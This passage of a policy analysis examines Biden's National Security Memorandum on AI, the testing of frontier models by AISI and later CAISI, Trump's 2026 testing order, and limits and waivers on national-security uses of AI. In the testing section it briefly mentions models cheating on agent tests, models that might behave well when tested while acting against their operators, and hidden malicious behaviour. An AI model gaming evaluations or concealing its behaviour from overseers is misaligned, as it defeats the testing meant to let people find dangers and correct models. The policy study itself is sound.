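CSIS thinks the memorandum explained the chip controls after the fact. Some allies had found the military reasons too weak to justify reversing 25 years of trade and technology policy. The fuller reason was that the United States considered leadership in frontier AI vital, which it had mostly left unsaid in public until the memorandum. If CSIS is right, the memorandum announced a policy that was already in force.

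Biden's October 2023 order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), initially looks different because the first of its eight principles was that AI "must be safe and secure". The second was that innovation and competition would allow the United States to lead in AI. The other six dealt with workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and leadership abroad. The order also told agencies to speed up visas for AI experts and launched the shared computing programme for researchers that the memorandum continued.

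The 2023 executive order on AI emphasized safety more than the memorandum did, and rivals less. This difference may reflect the documents' subjects rather than a change in priorities. The order covered the whole economy and left military and intelligence matters to a later document, so it would naturally mention consumers and workers more often than a memorandum addressed to military and intelligence officials.

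CSET's researchers saw the memorandum as a continuation of earlier policy. Hanna Dohmen wrote that its three pillars "closely follow and advance" the principles of Biden's earlier AI policies, citing the chip controls and the diplomacy on AI governance. In her view, competition with China was a backdrop, and the text was largely about how the government would adopt and use AI. The White House's fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), also presented the memorandum as building on the 2023 order. An administration has obvious reasons to call its own policy consistent, but others traced the memorandum's roots further back. DFRLab's *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary organised by a research group at the Atlantic Council, listed among the memorandum's foundations the CHIPS Act, which subsidises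 American chip factories, and two executive orders from Trump's first term. The host of the Lawfare podcast also cautioned against treating the memorandum as if it had emerged "out of thin air".

Biden's memorandum continued earlier policy but strengthened the measures for both competition and testing. Constanza Vidal Bustamante of CNAS noted that the 2023 order had already tried to attract foreign talent, but that Biden now called this a national security priority. Her colleague Caleb Withers thought the memorandum called for more sustained work than the order, which had required many one-time reports, and gave the enduring capability for testing as his example. Shea-Blymyer observed that AISI had so far mostly written guidance, and now had to test models, develop benchmarks and act as the government's link with industry.

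The best argument that Biden eased demands on industry for the sake of the AI race is that the memorandum asked companies only to volunteer, whereas his executive order a year earlier had imposed requirements. Section 4.2 of the 2023 order directed the Commerce Department to make companies developing the most powerful models report their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of their safety tests. Until the department set its own criteria, this duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them.

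But the memorandum did not replace the reporting requirement. The order was still in force when Biden signed the memorandum, and section 3.3 describes the new testing duties as consistent with the order's wider tasks on safety. The administration was also trying to strengthen the reporting requirement. On 9 September 2024, about six weeks earlier, it had announced a draft regulation in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The lawyers Egan, Simon and colleagues (2024) explained in *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* that the regulation would require quarterly filings under the Defense Production Act.

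The reporting rule required a company to give the government the results of its own safety tests, but did not require it to let government experts test the model. Biden's memorandum added government testing, but only with the company's consent.

The combination of voluntary and compulsory parts ended when Trump revoked the 2023 order on taking office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies the revoking order as Executive Order 14148. Only the voluntary part remained, which makes the memorandum look gentler on companies than Biden's policy was when he signed it.

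## The testing mandate and whether it lasted

Section 3.3 of the memorandum, on testing frontier models, is the main evidence for the reading that emphasizes testing. The tests outlasted both Biden's presidency and the memorandum. But the official list of dangers to test for got shorter, and more of the methods became secret. Much of the work would probably have continued even if Biden had signed nothing.

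### Who was to test what

Biden split the testing between a civilian office, AISI, and the secret agencies. AISI was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. He made it the government's first point of contact for developers willing to have their models tested, before or after release. It was to work without classified information and examine whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also had to test for "system autonomy", which in the first tests meant checking whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and whether it could automate the making of other models with dangerous abilities. This is close to what safety researchers call loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

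AISI had until 22 April 2025 to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release. It was to report its findings to the developer and the National Security Advisor, and suggest fixes to make before release. If another agency discovered that a model could seriously harm the public, AISI would pass the warning to the developer, so that companies heard from one office instead of several.

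The classified testing went to agencies that already held the relevant secrets. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, had 120 days to build quick, systematic tests of whether a model could detect, create or worsen cyber threats. The Energy Department was to attempt the same for nuclear and radiological dangers, through the office that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The department needed computers cleared for weapons secrets, automated sets of questions, a way for human experts to probe a model, and a secure, legal route for moving companies' models into government facilities. It had 30 days after receiving a model to finish a first evaluation. It was to test the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after further training to make it more capable. Someone who steals or downloads a model can also retrain it,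 so testing only the original may understate the danger.

Classified tests for chemical and biological weapons were at an earlier stage. Officials first had to write a plan for them by 22 May 2025. They had to consider, among other problems, that a foreign government might mistake the tests for weapons research, because checking whether a model can design a pathogen looks much like designing one.

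AISI also had to report to the president each year on what the tests had found, whether any fixes had worked and how good the testing methods were. Biden did not require AISI to publish the report.

### The case for a home in the security agencies

An official called the memorandum "a formal charter for the AI Safety Institute" (AISI). AISI needed one because it was less than a year old and Congress had passed no law establishing it. Having its duties listed in a presidential document made AISI's position more secure, although the next president could withdraw the memorandum.

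So the testing had to rely mainly on politics for protection. Tests for weapons risks have support in both parties, and industry has little reason to lobby against voluntary tests. The NSA and the Energy Department also share the work, so closing one small office in the Commerce Department would not end it.

Shaw thought the tests might survive for such reasons, and also pointed out that Trump's own 2019 order on AI had treated safety and security concerns as barriers to adoption, so Trump could keep the tests without sharing Biden's outlook. But Shaw was not confident, because some conservatives suspected large technology firms of using safety to hold off smaller competitors, and Trump might find it easier to repeal the whole memorandum than to remove only the parts he disliked.

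There is also a practical argument for involving the security agencies, which have people with clearances and secret knowledge that AISI's staff would otherwise lack. Some of the testing has to be secret to be any good. Publishing a thorough test of nuclear weapons knowledge would tell a weapons designer which questions matter, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass.

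All this supports the claim that testing will survive a change of government, but it gives much less reason to think the tests will stay the same. Once officials defend testing as a matter of national security, tests for risks that do not obviously threaten national security seem optional, and a new administration can drop them while keeping the programme. Bias is the clearest example. Biden had told AISI to consider privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression "as appropriate", and Shaw expected provisions on bias to be dropped first. Loss of control is a less clear case, because it could gravely threaten national security, but it need not involve a foreign enemy, and the evidence for it is harder to show to a sceptic than a working cyberattack.

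### What safety advocates asked for

The Future of Life Institute responded four days after the memorandum with a statement by its policy specialist Hamza Chaudhry. He called the memorandum "a critical step" towards addressing the risks of unchecked AI development, especially in defence and weapons of war. He praised its support for AISI and its plans to bring more AI expertise into government, and thought these measures would make the United States and the world safer if agencies carried them out.

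Chaudhry warned against "a purely competitive approach" and argued that the United States had to work with its strategic competitors as well as its allies, for its own security as much as anyone else's. He called for compulsory requirements and asked the government to turn the memorandum's recommendations into policy regardless of who won the election eight days later.

Others who cared about safety were also pleased, mostly with qualifications. Caleb Withers of CNAS, who had praised the "enduring capability" for testing, wrote that the security agencies could not fully adopt frontier models until they became more trustworthy, robust and explainable, and that all three were still serious problems. His colleague Vivek Chilukuri noted that the companies building frontier models largely governed themselves. He thought Washington would need a new kind of shared governance with them, and that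 the memorandum's success depended on "whether the next administration picks up the baton".

Chaudhry wants compulsory rules, but compulsory testing might not have lasted. Under section 3.3, a developer could refuse a test or ignore its result. That is a serious weakness in a safety measure, but it may also have saved the testing programme, which outlived the compulsory reports that Trump ended on his first day in office. The comparison is imperfect because Republicans had campaigned by name against the 2023 order that required the reports, while few voters had heard of the memorandum. Still, Shaw records that conservatives had opposed the compulsory reports in particular.

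An advocate could reply that a test anyone can refuse is hardly worth saving. Whether that is right depends on how many companies refused.

### Tests that began before the memorandum

AISI had outlined the work in section 3.3 more than four months before Biden ordered it. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, set out a plan to build "a new government capability to directly test frontier models" in *U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Kelly, 2024), a set of slides dated 11 June 2024. AISI would look first at abilities that could threaten national security, and would share what it learned with developers. Kelly also made the argument about speed that Sullivan made later: "safety breeds trust, trust provides confidence in adoption, and adoption accelerates innovation".

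The companies had also agreed by then. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* dates the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to August 2024. The official who spoke of a charter said in the same remarks that AISI had already secured these agreements.

AISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published a joint pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024, less than four weeks after the memorandum. Anthropic had released the model on 22 October, two days before Biden signed, so the testers must have done their work before he gave the order. A second joint test, of OpenAI's o1, followed in December. If both tests count, AISI had tested the required two frontier models four months before the deadline.

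There is much stronger evidence that the memorandum led to the taskforce AISI announced on 20 November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes the taskforce, called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), as putting into practice an approach "directed by the recent National Security Memorandum on AI". AISI chaired it, and the first members included the Defense Department and the NSA, the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They were to design tests together and run joint exercises in which experts try to make a model do harm, covering subjects from nuclear security to conventional military capabilities.

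The taskforce closely matches the memorandum's division of labour, and a year-old office in the Commerce Department would have struggled to get the NSA and the nuclear laboratories to join a group it chaired unless the White House wanted it. The credit in the announcement is weak evidence that the memorandum led to the taskforce, because new offices like to cite the president when they announce something.

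### From AISI to CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's statement, he complained that censorship and regulation had gone on for too long "under the guise of national security", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He was attacking the link to national security that was supposed to protect the testing programme. But he kept the programme, and promised in the same statement that AI systems would remain secure by "our national security standards".

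Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School the next day, found this language somewhat contradictory. He concluded that the administration was still committed to AI standards but had shifted the emphasis from safety to secure innovation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, was more positive. In its response, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie saw the core mission continuing under a new name and attributed this to support from lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public.

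By late November 2026 the office had yet another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The federal government had by then adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI in general, although, according to Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, some experts thought it more aspirational than accurate. So the new name does not mean that the office had turned its attention to machines cleverer than people. Its mission, as published in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is close to the one Lutnick announced in 2025. It differs from section 3.3 in several places:

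| Subject | Section 3.3, October 2024 | The centre's mission, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Included | Included, as examples of "demonstrable risks" |
| System autonomy | Included | Not named |
| Privacy, discrimination, free expression | Included "as appropriate" | Not named |
| Rivals' AI systems | Not named | Abilities, adoption, security flaws and hidden malicious behaviour |
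| Foreign regulation of American technology | Not named | Guard against "burdensome" rules |

Shaw was right about bias. It is odd that free expression went too, given Lutnick's complaint about censorship.

The omission of "system autonomy" may matter more. The list of demonstrable risks begins with "such as", so the centre can test for others, and it has not dropped the subject. Its research blog has discussed models that cheat on tests of AI agents, and NIST has listed work on how developers should prepare for incidents during training and evaluation. But "demonstrable" sets a standard of proof that some dangers meet more easily than others. A tester can show that a model writes working attack code, but it is much harder to show in advance that a model will act against its operators' wishes, particularly if it behaves well when tested. The mission does direct the centre to look for "covert,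 malicious behavior", though only in adversaries' systems.

The number of tests still grew. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned CAISI to work with leading American developers. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of named companies to five. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. That is far more than the two tests Biden had asked for, though the total includes tests done after release as well as before. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what a model can do if someone defeats them. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies could take part and give feedback through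 the taskforce.

The leading American developers mostly did not refuse voluntary testing, which is a reasonable answer to advocates who doubt it. But outsiders can't tell how often the developers changed a model because of CAISI's findings, or whether they offered it every model they should have.

CAISI's published evaluations differ from its private ones. The two public reports of late 2024 covered American models, while the reports on named models that NIST has listed since the renaming cover Chinese ones. In September 2025 NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found that the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American developers in performance, cost, security and adoption. Two months later NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* judged that a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot, was China's most capable at its release. Digital Watch's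 *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported in 2026 that DeepSeek's newer model was cheaper to use than a comparable American one on five of seven tests. Evaluations of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 came later that year.

These reports can protect American buyers from insecure software. A government that wants to win the AI race can also use them to see how far ahead it is. Biden founded AISI to test American models for danger, but the new administration clearly valued this second use of its work. Biden had left room for it by telling AISI to measure models' general abilities as well as their dangers.

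### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump signed a separate executive order on frontier testing three days before he rescinded the memorandum. He had postponed the order in May, and some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* explains that both the May draft and the final text ruled out that kind of oversight. The order followed a jump in the hacking ability of the newest models, especially Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the company had first given only to selected organisations so that they could find weaknesses in their software.

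The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) put three bodies in charge: the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks. They had 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify. The three bodies were also to design a voluntary framework with developers. It lets a company ask whether a model it is building qualifies, and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The company and the government then choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

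The order sets a period of access, which Biden's memorandum did not. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* noted that an earlier draft had reportedly allowed 90 days. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* presented the order as a move towards caution, because review before release leaves time to repair flaws.

In other ways the order is much narrower. Its testing section concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that could guide someone through making a nerve agent but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements. But while Biden had put the Commerce Department in charge of unclassified testing, Trump required the three lead agencies only to consult the department, through the director of NIST.

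In the week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI was to continue testing internally. According to Gizmodo's summary of the report, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of those who gave the instruction, and some officials thought the order gave a new group the work that CAISI was already doing.

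The pause provided a small test of the claim that security would win support in both parties. On 26 June the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Trump's science adviser, asking them to let CAISI continue its work and publish its research where possible. He gave reasons that a China hawk could share, noting that CAISI had publicly compared Chinese models with American ones and had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd also wanted CAISI and the NSA to work together. He did not mention loss of control or bias.

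Publication resumed, at least for Chinese models. That summer UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which they found was behind the leading closed American models in cyber ability. The GLM reports also came after the pause. By December NIST was asking for comments on a draft guide to measuring how much AI improves what a person can do, with a deadline of February 2027.

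The White House kept the new framework secret. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, that officials finished it on schedule at the start of August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The White House official who announced its completion gave no details of how the government would measure models or report the results. The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the contents, which left other developers and even allied governments unsure what the framework contained. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

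There are good reasons to keep a test's questions secret, but they don't justify hiding which companies take it. The Cato Institute (2026), which favours free markets and is sceptical of AI regulation, objected that the public would not learn which companies the framework covered, what criteria the government used or who received early access. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) asked for verifiable evidence rather than trust in institutions. When a test is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it is demanding, and a company that passes can advertise the result either way.

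### How voluntary was it?

Within two weeks of the June order, the administration forced Anthropic to disable its newest and most powerful models, for what the company called unspecified national security reasons, PBS News reported in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) described the action as a federal ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5 and called it chaotic. During a cybersecurity review that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic restricted new models to customers the administration had approved, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*.

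The June order grants no power to do this. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release. But that sentence covers only that section, so officials can still use any other powers they have. A developer deciding whether to volunteer for a test now had to consider what the government might do to it if it declined.

The intervention was compulsory in a sense, but it was hardly the kind of compulsory requirement Chaudhry had asked for. With a requirement, every company knows in advance what it must do, whereas Anthropic says it was not even told exactly what the concern was. The security specialist Alex Stamos told Broadband Breakfast that, for an administration that wanted to beat China, the intervention was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do".

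Stamos may be right about the policy, but his complaint is useful evidence on the larger question. In June 2026, an administration openly committed in its official documents to winning the race put security first and held back its own country's leading companies, because it thought a model was dangerous enough. It did so without published standards, and an established testing programme ought to make such improvisation unnecessary.

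### What the memorandum can take credit for

The company agreements are the weakest evidence that the memorandum had a lasting effect. Two of the five predate it. When NIST announced the other three, it credited the Commerce Secretary and the AI Action Plan, and said that CAISI had renegotiated the older two on the same basis. MacKenzie's explanation, broad support among politicians and companies, would also hold without the memorandum. OpenAI was still calling for a stronger CAISI in June 2026, when the memorandum was coming to an end. Mythos did more to bring about the June order than anything Biden signed.

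The memorandum probably helped AISI most in the first half of 2025. For more than four months after Trump revoked the 2023 order, until Lutnick announced the new mission, it was the only presidential instruction in force that assigned AISI work by name. No law required AISI to exist, and the political climate was hostile, so the office could easily have disappeared in that time. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials spared it because of the memorandum or had not yet decided what to do with it.

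Some of the memorandum's wording also seems to have survived. Biden made AISI the "primary United States Government point of contact" for private developers, and Lutnick made CAISI "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government". Both assigned it unclassified testing, with help from the security agencies. The centre's mission still had these features in November 2026, more than five months after the memorandum ceased to apply. Biden's officials said they had created AISI for this role, so the memorandum may only have recorded an existing idea.

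The taskforce is the only surviving institution directly connected to the memorandum. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, and CAISI still convened it.

The NSA's part is harder to judge. Biden had ordered it to have classified cyber tests ready by 21 February 2025. In June 2026 Trump ordered the NSA and two partners to "develop and maintain" a classified process for much the same purpose. Perhaps the earlier tests were late or inadequate, or perhaps the new process built on them. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework was expected to mirror evaluations already under way, which favours the second explanation, but it did not specify whose evaluations they were. Either way, the argument that a security purpose would keep testing going proved largely correct. But that purpose also hurt the office the argument was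 meant to protect, because the NSA was an obvious agency to put in charge once frontier models looked like a serious cyber threat.

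## Limits on the government's own use of AI

The Framework governed officials' use of AI in national security systems. Its civilian counterpart was M-24-10, a memorandum the White House Office of Management and Budget had issued in March 2024. Together, the two covered nearly every federal use of AI. The exceptions included basic research and trying out a product before buying it.

### The bans

The White House listed nine things that agencies must not use AI to do. One was to take humans out of decisions on using nuclear weapons. Two more covered acts that were illegal anyway: "unlawfully" suppressing free speech or the right to a lawyer, and "unlawfully" disadvantaging people for traits such as race or religion. The other six left some room:

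| Subject | What agencies must not do with AI | What they could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Protected activity | Profile, target or track people "based solely on" their use of rights such as free speech | Do so if they also had another basis |
| Emotions | Infer a person's emotional state | Do so for a "lawful and justified reason" |
| Biometrics | Infer religion, ethnicity or politics from biometric data alone | Combine biometrics with other data |
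| Immigration | Make the final decision on a person's status or entry | Advise the official who decides |
| Civilian casualties | Estimate them before a strike without rigorous testing and trained oversight | Estimate them with both |
| Intelligence reports | Circulate reports "based solely on" AI without a warning | Circulate them with a warning |

Civil-liberties lawyers objected most to the word "solely". Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center both argued in Just Security that an agency wanting to watch a protester can usually find an additional reason to do so. Toomey said the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had long got around similar limits by citing another basis, "however vague or unfounded".

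They are right about the wording, but deleting the word would have gone too far, because it would have barred an analyst from considering anything a suspected bomber had lawfully posted online. The drafters could have been stricter by requiring the other reason to be sufficient by itself.

A less noticed phrase weakens all nine bans by limiting them to cases where an agency uses AI "with the intent or purpose" of doing the forbidden thing. If a system's training data leads it to flag Muslims more often than other people, and nobody intended this, the agency has not broken the ban on religious discrimination. Accidental discrimination falls under the Framework's safeguards instead, which an agency can waive, unlike the bans.

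Campaigners had asked for stricter limits than the government adopted. In a July 2024 letter published by the Brennan Center (2024), twelve organisations, including the ACLU, asked the White House to ban or heavily restrict mass surveillance, emotion recognition, predictive policing, social media monitoring and the use of AI to choose targets for strikes. The government banned emotion recognition, but Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, warn that the exception for lawful and justified reasons could cover combat. The list of bans does not include mass surveillance or the use of AI to choose targets. According to Breaking Defense's *How new White House AI memo impacts, and restricts, the Pentagon* (2024), the documents seldom forbid a use outright and more often allow it if the agency completes a long checklist.

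### High-impact uses and the checklist

The checklist applied to high-impact uses. Officials could argue over whether an AI's output was a "principal basis" for a decision, so the White House listed activities that it presumed to be high-impact whenever AI "controls or significantly influences" the outcome. They include:

- tracking people in real time by biometrics alone
- labelling someone a suspected terrorist or an insider threat
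- deciding a person's immigration status
- handling materials that someone could turn into chemical, biological or nuclear weapons
- releasing malicious software that can spread or rewrite itself without human oversight

Facial recognition and social media monitoring, which the civilian rules already treated as sensitive, also counted if they took place in the United States, affected Americans or related to immigration. A separate Pentagon directive covered autonomous weapons.

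From 22 April 2025, an agency had to complete the checklist before using any high-impact system, new or existing. It had to record the system's purpose, benefits and risks, and explain why AI suited the task better than the alternatives. It was not supposed to use a system whose benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks. It also had to check the data, look for differences in accuracy between demographic groups, train the operators, make a human accountable for decisions, and keep monitoring the system afterwards. Someone outside the development team also had to evaluate the system, but only "to the extent practicable".

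The agency also had to test the system in a realistic setting. Toh and Ayoub describe two cases that show why. In 2021 the Air Force tested a target recognition system on footage shot from an angle that its training had not covered, and the system detected missile threats correctly only 25% of the time. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that software developed under Project Maven, the Pentagon's main programme for finding targets with AI, correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30% in snow, while soldiers did so 84% of the time.

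### A name on a watchlist

An agency might want software that suggests names for a terrorism watchlist by scoring travellers on their flights, phone contacts and online posts.

The agency first has to decide whether the software is part of a national security system. If it is, the Framework applies. Otherwise, the civilian rules do. Patel complained that outsiders could not tell which programmes came under which rules, and so could not judge the safeguards.

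A traveller could get a high score partly because he has criticised American foreign policy online. The ban on profiling people for their speech would not protect him if his flights and contacts also counted towards the score.

This use is almost certainly high-impact, because the list of presumed high-impact cases includes labelling someone a suspected terrorist to inform a decision on whether he may enter the country. The agency could still argue that the software does not "significantly influence" the outcome because an analyst reviews every name. That argument is weak if analysts accept nearly every suggestion, but the agency itself decides whether the argument is good enough.

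Civilian agencies have relabelled systems in this way, and the public could see the changes because these agencies publish their inventories. FedScoop reported that the Energy Department had moved two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory from "high-impact" to "not high-impact", which exempted them from the risk requirements. The new label may well be right for an office assistant. Agencies under the Framework, by contrast, sent their yearly inventories of high-impact uses to the National Security Advisor and had no duty to publish them, so reporters could not have caught a similar change to the watchlist software.

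If the agency does accept the label, it has to test the software. Suppose a test covers a million travellers, 100 of whom are real threats. The software catches 99 of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, or 9,999 innocent people, so only about one flag in a hundred is correct. An analyst who knows only that the software is "99% accurate" will trust it far too much. The Framework required training against this kind of overreliance, known as automation bias.

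Then there is an attack abroad, and the agency wants to use the software at once on travellers from a region it has never covered. Checking whether the software treats ethnic groups there equally would take three months, but the agency's chief AI officer can waive the check. To do so, the officer has to consult the civil-liberties office or other relevant officials, assess the risks of this system, and find in writing that the check would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The Framework also allowed a waiver if the officer found that a safeguard would do exceptionally grave damage to national security, or would itself increase the risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety.

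An officer who waives a safeguard has to tell the agency's leaders immediately, and the department head and the National Security Advisor within three days. The waiver covers one system and lasts up to a year, and the Framework sets no limit on how many times the officer can renew it. Any safeguard the officer has not waived still applies.

The traveller learns none of this. Toomey called the absence of notice and redress "a huge hole", and it looks worse beside the Framework's treatment of federal employees. If AI helped an agency decide to deny an employee access to classified information, the agency had to tell the employee, as far as the law allowed, and offer an appeal to a human where practicable. The traveller had no such right, although the Framework suggested that oversight officials make sure agencies could "redress complaints".

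### Who would check the agencies

Toomey's deeper objection was that the new rules let the security agencies "continue policing themselves". Brianna Rosen, who had praised parts of the memorandum, also thought it would be a problem if intelligence agencies both ran the waiver process and assessed their own work. She wanted a mandatory external oversight board.

Past experience gave reason to doubt the internal checks. Patel wrote that the Department of Homeland Security's civil-rights and privacy offices had not stopped it from profiling people by race and religion or compiling intelligence reports on journalists. She blamed the offices' weak powers and a lack of support from the department's leaders. The Pentagon had also tried self-assessment, when its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, asked suppliers to fill in worksheets on responsible AI. According to Toh and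 Ayoub, a 2022 review found that suppliers tended to leave out even basic details of how their algorithms worked, and that the Pentagon lacked the staff or tools to check.

Ashley Deeks, who had noticed that agencies did not have to report to Congress, referred to the Framework as still to come in her commentary on the memorandum. She suggested that the National Security Council lead an interagency review of high-impact operations, like the reviews that reportedly precede targeted killings and cyberattacks. The Framework included no such review and left each agency to judge its own uses of AI.

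It did partly address her point about Congress. Civil-liberties officers had to describe every waiver, with the reasons and evidence for it, in the reports they make under a 2007 law. Those reports go to committees of Congress and to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent watchdog. Lawmakers could therefore learn about the waivers, though not the inventories. Patel decided to wait and see how much the reports would reveal, because such reports had often been "sanitized". The board was not able to press for more. Its *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that it lacked a quorum that September.

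The Framework also had defenders among people who distrust the security agencies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, had helped write Biden's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which made an exception for national security. On whether the memorandum had placed real limits on the agencies, he answered "kind of, maybe". He found the Framework more promising and was encouraged that it listed any forbidden uses at all. He concluded that the two documents went "a lot further" in protecting people than they strictly had to.

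He has a good case. No statute required an intelligence agency to test its software for ethnic bias before using it. The waivers had real checks too. CSIS pointed out that chief AI officers could not delegate the power to grant them and had to review them all every year. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence also had to publish how many waivers their agencies had issued and how many were still active. The totals alone would not show whether any waiver covered a watchlist, but a sudden rise would at least have given Congress a reason to ask questions.

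### When the mission and the safeguard conflict

The waiver let agencies put the mission ahead of safeguards in the hardest cases, and the choice of who could grant it made this worse. The Framework told chief AI officers to identify and remove barriers to using AI, and to advocate its benefits inside the agency and in public. The same officers decided whether a safeguard was an unacceptable barrier, and their duty to promote AI made it hard for them to be neutral.

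But the waiver is poor evidence that the race with China drove the policy. The phrase about an "unacceptable impediment" to operations comes from M-24-10, which applied to departments with no foreign rival. Biden's staff allowed waivers for operational need across the whole government. For national security systems, they added another ground for waivers and limited each waiver to a year. In their July letter, the twelve organisations had asked the White House to use M-24-10 as its baseline and to require that any waiver be "strictly necessary and time limited". The White House adopted the time limit, with renewals, but not the requirement of strict necessity.

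A safeguard can increase the risk to privacy, though Toh and Ayoub find it unclear how. For example, an agency checking whether its software treats religions equally may have to collect data on people's religion. Their complaint about the "unacceptable impediment" ground is stronger. The Framework doesn't define the term, so an agency in a hurry could count many delays as unacceptable impediments.

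A government that cared only about speed would have had little reason to write most of these rules. CSIS's argument that clear rules reassure nervous officials could explain the list of bans, but not the tests for bias, the independent evaluations or the published waiver totals, all of which take time or risk embarrassment. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who had worked on AI policy, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum struck a good balance between clear limits and rapid adoption. That roughly describes the text, which made safeguards the default and required written reasons from anyone who wanted to skip one. The view that competition came first therefore fits the Framework badly, unless agencies treated the written reasons as a formality.

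### What agencies did with the rules

There is some evidence that agencies adopted the Framework on paper, but almost none about how they applied it. According to Miller and Lennett's *White House AI Memo Promises to Balance National Security Interests* (2024), the memorandum required eight departments and offices to issue or update guidance in line with the Framework. DataGuidance's *ODNI discloses Intelligence Community Guidance* notes that the intelligence agencies, which moved quickly, disclosed interim guidance on buying and using large general-purpose models in November 2024, and that this guidance recognised the Framework's principles.

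A firmer step followed on 17 January 2025, three days before Biden left office, when Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence, signed a directive for all the intelligence agencies. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by her office (ODNI), required a common set of risk rules that included at least the Framework's restrictions and safeguards. Agencies had to report each waiver within three days to a chief AI officer for the whole intelligence community, who had to make it available to ODNI's civil-liberties officer. Waivers were therefore reported outside the agency that granted them, though still within the intelligence community.

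Haines went further than the Framework in places. She ordered a central register of AI models and periodic audits, and narrowed one of the "solely" loopholes. The Framework required a warning only on reports that rested entirely on AI. Her directive required agencies to tell recipients about any data that AI had "produced or substantially influenced", unless secrecy or operational needs prevented it.

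The directive remained in force after the change of president. Trump's officials made what they called technical amendments to reflect his January 2025 orders on diversity programmes, gender and Biden's revoked policies. The amended version still cites NSM-25 and the Framework and requires their safeguards. Officials had therefore checked the directive for Biden policies to remove and left these safeguards in place. This is better evidence that the administration chose to keep them than the fact that Trump had not yet rescinded the memorandum.

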